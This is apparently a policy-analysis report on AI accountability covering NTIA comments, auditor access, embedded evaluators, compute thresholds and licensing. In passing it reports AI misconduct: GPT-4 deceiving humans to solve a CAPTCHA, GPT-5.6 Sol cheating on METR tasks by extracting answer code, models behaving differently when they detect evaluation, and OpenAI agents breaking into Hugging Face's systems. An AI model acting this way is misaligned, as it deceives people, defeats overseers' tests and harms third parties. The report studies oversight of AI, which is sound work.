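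The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Oxford, described the same problems in its *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). It wrote that there were too few independent auditors, that auditors often lacked access to the models, and that no reliable tests existed for many of the features they would want to check. GovAI still recommended that the government "soon" require outside audits of foundation models both before and after deployment.

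### The tests that existed in 2023

Anthropic sorted existing evaluations into four kinds and found faults in all of them.

Multiple-choice tests work like school exams. MMLU covers subjects from mathematics to law, BIG-bench combines 204 tests, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures social bias on nine characteristics, including race, gender identity and religion. These tests are easy to score, but people do not normally give a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so a good score may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. BIG-bench's tests also varied in quality because so many people had written them.

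Anthropic used BBQ, a bias test, to show how expensive evaluations are. A question in its style might describe an older and a younger person and ask which of them struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to tell. A model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. Eight researchers worked on BBQ for six months, though not full time, and Anthropic put the total at about 2.5 person-years. BBQ tests for only one type of harm, and twenty tests of similar difficulty would take about 50 person-years. A university department would struggle to pay for that, but a company that had spent tens of millions of dollars training a model could afford it. The cost therefore mattered more for deciding who should pay for the tests than for deciding whether to write them.

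Anthropic's second category was testing by outside organisations. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) measures many models in the same way so that people can compare them. But Claude and GPT-4 responded best to different styles of prompt, so a uniform test could make one look less capable than it was. Anthropic also put the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in this category, and said that ARC was still developing its standards, tools and expertise.

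Other evaluations, including red teaming, rely on human judgement. Anthropic also asked crowdworkers to compare models and choose the more helpful or harmless one. It turned their choices into an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. But it was unsure whether helpfulness and harmlessness were the best qualities to measure.

A developer can use one model to test another. Anthropic had a language model write true-or-false statements to reveal traits such as a desire for power. Human reviewers agreed 90–100% of the time that the statements tested the intended trait. Automatic scoring could be less reliable. RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how easily a model produces toxic language, depends on a classifier that often gives false positives and can flag harmless text in African American Vernacular English as toxic. Training a model to score better on this test might teach it to avoid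 the dialect.

Dangerous capability evaluations could use any of these methods. Anthropic called this research area "nascent" and warned that many people outside the AI companies wrongly assumed that precise tests already existed for whatever policymakers cared about.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since a regulator that distrusts the tests may postpone requiring them. But GovAI, which did not sell AI models, reached much the same view. Flaws in the tests also matter more for some legal requirements than for others. A law that bans any model scoring below 80% on a flawed test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Requiring developers to let outsiders attack a model and to report the results can work even with imperfect methods, as long as nobody treats a report that finds no problems as proof of safety.

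GovAI suggested that auditors choose their method based on how much they already know. They would use benchmarks where good ones exist, and otherwise try to elicit a particular harmful behaviour. If they did not know what to look for, they would need open-ended research, including research on the model's inner workings. Thornton and colleagues singled out three things to examine: dangerous capabilities, whether the model behaves as its developer and user intend, and whether its outputs are truthful.

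### ARC's early evaluations

ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. GovAI's comment mentions one result, that the model, with prompting, tricked humans into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A model would have to overcome many other obstacles to keep itself running without human help.

Anthropic said the main difficulty in its work with ARC was capabilities elicitation, or finding out what a model can do when someone uses it well. Suppose an auditor asks a model to rent a server and it fails, but it succeeds after an engineer who helped build it rewrites the instructions. Without that engineer, the auditor would have reported that the model could not rent a server.

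Supporting ARC took up a lot of Anthropic's time, and the company concluded that auditors needed both engineering and research skills before they could form an independent view. This direct experience of an early evaluation supports Anthropic's claim that outsiders were not ready to work alone in 2023. However, it comes from only one partnership, and the access that Anthropic gave ARC also affected how much ARC could do by itself.

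### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads the answers, as any customer can. This is enough for some questions. For example, an auditor can send a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a section of its final report, NTIA accepts that inputs and outputs may be enough to detect unlawful discrimination. Customer access also adds little risk, because the auditor gets nothing that a paying user could not get.

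Anthropic said that auditors of highly capable models needed more than customer-level access. A model can often perform new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. A criminal could fine-tune the model, so an auditor who tests only the standard version may miss what the criminal could make it do.

The next level is a fine-tuning interface. The auditor supplies examples, the developer's computers retrain the model on them, and the auditor tests the result without holding the weights. For instance, a model may refuse all 50 requests for help with a cyberattack, then complete 20 of the attacks after the auditor fine-tunes it on examples of compliance, which shows that the refusals had hidden a skill. In 2023 Anthropic was building such an interface for ARC. It considered this less risky than handing over weights, though an auditor could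 still leak what it learned, and a hacker who broke into the auditor's account could fine-tune the model in the same way.

Full access to the weights lets an auditor retrain the model freely and study its internal calculations. Anthropic said existing behavioural tests did not need this access, but future tests based on interpretability might. Giving auditors this access also risks theft of the weights, which the developer cannot undo. Anthropic said it could not keep its weights secure if outside companies regularly had access.

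NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) quotes ARC's argument that auditors need resources to "simulate the level of access" that a malicious actor would have after stealing a model. By this standard, if a thief could remove a model's safeguards in a day, an auditor should be able to try the same thing. Auditors would not necessarily need the weights, since a good enough fine-tuning interface could reproduce much of what a thief would do. ARC also suggested copying the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

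GovAI objected to customer-level access partly because outsiders often got it only after a model was on sale. It proposed a secure "research API" with several tiers. The most trusted auditors could see a model's architecture and training data, fine-tune the model, and compare different versions. The developer or a third party could run the interface, and to reduce the risk of leaks, an outside board could review requests.

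The AI Policy and Governance Working Group went further in its *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) and asked the government to make some access compulsory. It also asked the government to scrutinise "no audit" clauses, which companies use to forbid outsiders to examine their products. Casper, Ezell and colleagues agreed with ARC and GovAI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). NTIA reported that commenters saw lack of access as one of the main barriers to accountability. It wanted the government to help researchers gain access, with checks on who they were and limits on what they could see.

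### Independence from the developer

More access did not solve the conflict of interest Anthropic had described. Engineers who help an auditor test their own product may try less hard than a hostile outsider would, even without meaning to.

Anthropic's proposed exchange of staff between companies and auditors could also reduce the security problem, since an auditor working at the company's offices would not need to take the weights elsewhere. But Anthropic said in its recommendations that the exchanges would create their own conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan to an auditor, for example, would expect to return to the developer and might hold shares in it.

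Thornton and colleagues said that a developer should not have exclusive control over when an audit starts, who conducts it, what it covers, what the auditors see or what they publish. A third party would help make these decisions. They also pointed to France, where two separate firms must audit a listed company's accounts and submit a joint report that highlights any disagreements. With two auditors, if one failed to get a model to write malicious software and the other succeeded after fine-tuning it, a regulator would learn about both results. However, joint audits would need more auditors, and there were already too few.

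Developers also face a conflict of interest when they pay their evaluators, and this conflict had grown by 2026 as evaluation became a larger business. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The investment should greatly reduce the shortage of testers that Anthropic complained of in 2023, but it also makes a new source of testers depend on a developer's money.

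### Outside testing after 2023

For about a year after the comments, outside access seems to have narrowed. ARC's evaluation team, which became a separate nonprofit now called METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) reported that the team appeared to have received no special access since then. Companies that had praised outside testing in June 2023 were under no obligation to continue it.

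Outside testers' access later improved. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It said it had worked with outside organisations including the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw "chain of thought", the working a model writes out before it answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing.

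Outsiders could therefore see far more of these models than ARC could in 2023, and often earlier. The worry about access had eased, although the companies still decided who got it.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

In 2023, the main worry about the tests was that testers would lack the skill to find a model's dangerous abilities. By 2026, testers also had to deal with models that exploited faults in a test or detected that they were being tested.

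METR ran into both problems in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

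| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-term trend in AI progress and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far more capable than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well have been right, but because the independent test had failed, METR had to rely partly on the developer's own results. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that auditors depended on the companies they examined. By 2026 METR had much more expertise of its own but still needed the developer's help, though in a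 different form.

Tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 4 of 100 tasks that look like real work, but in none of 100 obviously artificial tests. The artificial tests would not reveal that it hides mistakes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and that joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

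Good test results can be harder to interpret than bad ones. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thought a traditional test before release could not settle the matter, and that assessors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

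Apollo Research, a nonprofit when it began testing models for deception, made a broader case against relying on tests of the finished model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it pointed out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. It cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so stood to gain from the argument, but the incident supports it.

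The 2023 comments partly anticipated the risks a model can pose before release. Anthropic recommended reviews during training as well as before deployment, and GovAI wanted a first assessment before training began. But the red-teaming mandate Anthropic proposed applied only before a release, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

### Assessors inside the companies

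In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to that of its employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and six METR staff began working in its offices with company equipment. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

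Sizov's Ukrainian-language news report (2026) gives the terms for METR at Anthropic. Apollo Research and Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published their own:

| Assessor | People and time | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have them | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
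| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

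All three can publish their conclusions and tell readers when redactions have affected them. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it has more control over whether Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so.

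Transluce stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's arrangements therefore fell short of Altman's promise. The public will not see Transluce's results on internal models. This restriction is especially important because Apollo located some of the worst risks in internal use. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce took no payment, though OpenAI covered its computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent.

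METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than an outside assessment.

A company's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew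 what kind of material was missing.

The outcome resembles the audits under non-disclosure agreements that Anthropic suggested in 2023. Embedding assessors eases the earlier concern about model weights, which can stay on the developer's computers. But assessors can show less of their reasoning as they learn more from confidential material. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders would struggle to repeat a test if they cannot see the evidence or use the model.

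Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, a model ARC had recommended to NTIA. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. These ties do not show that METR's findings are biased, and METR has been open about both the ties and the redactions. Gyges's objection about METR's authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, while a bank cannot send its examiners away.

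## Which models the duties should cover

A law that requires testing needs criteria for which models it covers, because a duty covering every model would include the spam filters that SIIA wanted to leave alone, and a list of named models would be out of date within months. The comments to NTIA contain three main criteria. A duty can apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, models that can do certain dangerous things, or models that people use for certain purposes, such as lending or medicine.

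### Compute, capability and use

Few companies relied on only one of these triggers. Anthropic and Microsoft saw compute as a stand-in until capability could be measured. Altman had told senators that he would prefer a capability threshold.

| Trigger | Main supporters in 2023 | When a regulator can check it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | OpenAI; Microsoft as a starting point | Before training, from the developer's plans | Dangerous models that were cheap to train |
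| Measured capability | Anthropic; Microsoft as a later replacement for compute | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that testers fail to find |
| Use | Google, IBM, SIIA, Business Roundtable | Once someone has a particular use for the model | General-purpose models that criminals misuse |

The best argument for using compute to decide which models are covered is that a developer knows how much a model will use before training starts. A regulator can check that figure against the developer's hardware orders, and a small company can be sure that a high threshold won't affect it. OpenAI gave a related reason to set the scope carefully, saying that new rules for highly capable models should preserve everyone's ability to "fairly compete and innovate".

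Basing the duties on a model's capabilities would target what people are worried about. A model that can design a pathogen may take the same amount of computing to train as one that can only write film scripts. Anthropic suggested measuring specific dangers directly. For example, testers could assess whether a model is dangerously persuasive by measuring how much it changes the beliefs of a varied group of people on a given topic.

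How a model is used matters most for the kinds of harm that prompted NTIA's inquiry. Suppose an employer screens job applications with a small model that took 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a millionth of the amount Anthropic had in mind for its registry. The model could unfairly reject thousands of people, but no plausible compute threshold would cover it and a test for cyberattack skills would not flag it, so only a rule about hiring would apply. A law could therefore reasonably combine triggers, using one for hiring tools and another for models that might help someone make a weapon.

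### Anthropic's stopgap

In its comment, Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as the cutoff for registering a training run and as a "rough proxy" for when a new model needed another round of audits. But it also warned that rules based mainly on compute or dataset size would probably be "over- or under-inclusive", catching harmless models or missing dangerous ones. It added that such thresholds change rapidly as the technology advances.

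These positions are consistent for registration, since a duty that begins before training cannot depend on test results. The case for using compute is weaker for audits, because by then there is a model to examine. Anthropic called compute a stopgap until better evaluations were available, but did not say how good those evaluations would have to be to replace it.

### Working out the compute

Training compute is usually approximated as six operations per parameter per token. About two of these process the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

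A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

6 × 10¹² × (16.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model matches Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It comes to just over a third of Anthropic's figure.

The trillion-parameter model exceeds 10²⁶ by only 0.2%, much less than the error in the approximation. If its developer used 16.6 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.96 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, with no noticeable loss of ability. Any numerical threshold has this problem, and a developer that wants to avoid a duty can plan its training run to stay under the limit.

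Counting all of a model's parameters can also overstate the compute used to train it. Many large models use a design called "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the approximation should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth as much.

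The calculation covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model crosses the line only if the law counts both stages. It would then cross near the end of training, so a developer that had to register before training would need to include the later stages in its plans.

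### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, four and a half months after the comment period closed, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. It covered models above 10²⁶ operations. This matches Anthropic's figure, but the order does not mention Anthropic, and its drafters may have chosen the number independently.

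The order also treated compute as a stopgap, to be used until the Commerce Department set more detailed technical conditions. Its target was "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by their ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the compute threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower than the general one. This was sensible, since a specialised biology model could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot.

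A company above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it kept them secure
- how the model performed in red teaming based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to make it safer

NIST had not yet written that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on certain dangers, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

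In that interim period, companies had to report the results of "any red teaming they had done," so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report. A company with an alarming result had to disclose it, but the reporting duty gave officials no power to stop the release. The order therefore came close to Anthropic's proposals for registration and disclosure but left out the compulsory outside red teaming.

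In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules requiring companies to report every quarter. It had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

### Thresholds in later laws

States continued to use the 10²⁶ threshold after the order ended. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered some cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model. Illinois has since enacted legislation on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating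 the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union set a threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer can argue that its model does not carry that risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This flexibility deals with Anthropic's warning better than a fixed cutoff does, but it creates more work for officials and less certainty for developers.

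In June 2026, Anthropic moved to a threshold of 10²⁵ in its proposed framework for governments. It combined this with a financial test, so the duties would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

The two models in the earlier calculation would fare as follows:

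| Rule | Compute threshold | One trillion parameters (1.0 × 10²⁶) | 405 billion parameters (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 proposal | 10²⁶ or more | Barely crosses | Below |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Barely crosses | Below |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Barely crosses | Below |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Barely crosses | Below |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Crosses | Crosses |
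| Anthropic's 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵, plus the financial test | Crosses | Crosses |

David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, thought the 10²⁵ threshold was too low. In October 2026 he criticised a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that the threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. His concern about compute was reasonable, because training runs that only the largest companies can afford today will become cheaper. But a financial test like the one in Anthropic's framework would exempt start-ups while they were small.

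The same test creates a different gap, since a small company could train a dangerous model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, in which the state's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A model can also be large enough for a law to cover it without triggering a particular duty. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold depends on what happened, so a lower compute cutoff would not have made the incident reportable.

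### Most of the 2026 Claude models fell below 10²⁶

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

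A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Kaplan as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. So the models stayed below the line even with reinforcement learning counted.

The registry Anthropic proposed in 2023 would therefore have missed most of the company's own models three years later. If Executive Order 14110 had remained in force with its threshold unchanged, it would not have required Anthropic to report red-team results for those models. SB 53's definition of a frontier model also excludes them. Anthropic may still have tested them, but a law with this trigger would not have required it to.

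Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on backslashN's post, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the threshold would cover the models that probably matter most but miss much of the rest of the frontier. That would be only a partial failure, but a serious one for anyone who expected the threshold to give officials a full view of new capabilities.

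Nesov also considered how better algorithms would affect the threshold. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods made training three times as efficient, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of these rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶, so they would cover the first model but not the second. The second model would be just as dangerous, and more companies could afford to train it.

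Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, would help for roughly two years if efficiency improved threefold every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and would drop below the lower threshold soon after that. Anthropic's call for an annual review therefore makes more sense than a number written permanently into a statute. The company presumably also knew, when it proposed 10²⁵ in June, how many of its own models a higher threshold would exclude.

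Another remedy is to cover all of a developer's models once it has trained one large one. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, a qualifying developer would have to publish regular risk reports on every model it offers to outsiders and on any substantially riskier models it uses internally. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear in the report if the same company had also trained a much larger one. This approach would not cover a new developer whose only model was small but dangerous.

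The disclosure also weakens plans to police AI through hardware. Microsoft's proposed data-centre licence depended partly on operators noticing unusually large orders for computing. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring big clusters would fail sooner than their designers expected, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to produce dangerous capabilities. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and nobody has shown that they need little.

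### What a capability trigger would need

Kaplan's figures support the preference Anthropic expressed in 2023 for basing duties on capability. But the law would first have to name the capability and set a level. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the key steps, some with access to a model and some without, and compare how many succeed. If 5 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A legislator or regulator still has to decide whether 15 points is enough to trigger a duty, and whether the group without the model may use a search engine or an older chatbot.

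The results would also have to be reliable, and they often are not. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, so that choice would have determined whether a duty starting at 24 hours covered the model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them. A capability trigger would also worsen the conflict of interest that developers have when they test their own models, since a low score would spare them the duty.

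Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A check after pretraining would have shown little difference between them. In his response to Pachocki, Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might make models less safe. He proposed evaluating the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, along with how much of the developer's own research AI was doing. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies to take part.

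A capability trigger is also circular, because nobody knows whether a model crosses the threshold until someone tests it. In 2023 Anthropic proposed evaluating "all models" against the threshold, which taken literally would include students' projects and spam filters. A low compute threshold could narrow this down. Models above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP would have to take a fairly cheap screening test, and only those that showed dangerous abilities would face outside red teaming and the other costly duties. If the compute threshold caught a harmless model, its developer would spend a few days on testing. Regulators could add smaller models of a worrying kind, as Executive Order 14110 did for biology.

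California may take a broader approach. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Covering every company would avoid missing a dangerous model because it was cheap to train. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection about the cost of audits to small firms would apply again.

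## Whether to create a licence and a new regulator

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission from a body with its own AI experts before it builds or releases a model the law covers. Alternatively, existing agencies could apply their rules to AI products, and developers would not need permission for the model itself.

Licensing does not require a new agency. The FDA already approves some medical devices that use AI, so an existing agency can control what reaches the market. A new agency could inspect and fine developers without licensing them. Altman and Smith proposed a licence and an agency together, which may be why people often debated them as one idea.

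### Who decides, when, and what happens to a developer that fails

| Proposal | Who decides | At what moment | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named in the comment; a new agency in Altman's testimony | Before a developer creates the model | Not stated in the comment; Altman said the agency could take the licence away |
| Microsoft | A new agency | Before training and before release | No licence, though Smith set no pass mark |
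| Google | The agency for each field | Once someone has a use for the model | The agency can act against that use, but the model stays available |
| Anthropic | Probably a regulator | Before release, if the model crosses a risk threshold | Release halts until the safeguards are adequate |

The choice between a licence and existing law matters most when the evidence is unclear. If testers spend a month on a model and cannot agree whether it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a licence that covers release would make the developer wait until it satisfies the regulator. Under existing law, the developer could release the model, and an agency would have to show afterwards that somebody broke a rule. A licence therefore moves the burden of doubt from the public to the developer. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said how much doubt a regulator should accept, although that would largely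 determine how many models it refused.

Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted regulators to be able to prevent harm instead of suing after it happened. They recommended that the law require approval before anyone deploys a higher-risk application.

### Aircraft, drugs and banks

OpenAI compared its proposed licence to those in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. The comparison is reasonable in some ways. In AI, as in those industries, customers generally cannot check a product's safety themselves, a failure can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and companies make money by moving quickly.

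Even some opponents of new mandates accepted part of this reasoning. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart argued that markets already hold software companies to account, but acknowledged that markets can fail when a product harms third parties or when sellers know much more than buyers. A hospital that loses its records to malicious software written by a model is not the developer's customer, so it cannot punish the developer by switching to a rival.

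The comparison with aircraft and drugs is weaker for testing. An aircraft maker has to show that an airliner can continue its take-off after an engine fails, and a drug company tests a drug on patients with a particular disease. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and the tests for dangerous capabilities were poor in 2023. An AI product can also gain new abilities after release, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI added plugins, while a drug does not gain any after approval.

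In *Responses to NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that foundation models were too opaque for meaningful accountability. They asked the government to invest in public evaluations of these models and monitor the supply chain around them. A licensing agency would need both before it could set a sensible standard for granting licences.

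A government can require licences before there are agreed tests. In 1938 Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it didn't require well-controlled studies of whether they worked until 1962. An AI agency might similarly improve testing after licensing began, though its early decisions would be based on weak evidence.

Bank licensing is probably the closest match, because a bank's licence covers the institution rather than each loan. An AI agency could similarly check whether a developer protects its models' weights, reports large training runs and can halt a run that goes wrong. None of these checks requires an agreed test of what the model can do. A licence of this kind would have been practical in 2023, but it is much narrower than the one Altman described to senators, under which each model would have to pass specific tests.

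AI could instead be regulated like cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against the standards and do not need federal approval before selling them. This works partly because the government can order a recall. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

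### Whether licences protect the largest companies

Chilson and Rinehart warned that strict rules keep out new companies, which leaves established ones with less reason to please customers. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies influence the rules for their own benefit. They were writing about compulsory measures in general, but the warning about new companies applies especially to licences, because a company without one cannot compete.

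Suppose a licence costs $5 million in legal work, testing and security. That adds 1% to the costs of a company spending $500 million on a model, but takes a quarter of the money of a start-up that has raised $20 million. A six-month wait for a decision could hurt the start-up even more if it runs out of cash.

Developers of open models would also struggle to meet conditions such as monitoring a model after release, because they do not control who uses a downloadable model. Hammond (2023), an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* that open models are inherently hard to regulate and that existing ones were already good enough to produce convincing deepfakes and spam. A licence would not remove the copies already in circulation. Hammond expected defensive technology, such as AI that verifies content, to be more useful against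 these risks. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the government to encourage research on guardrails for open models, which might eventually give developers a licence condition they could meet.

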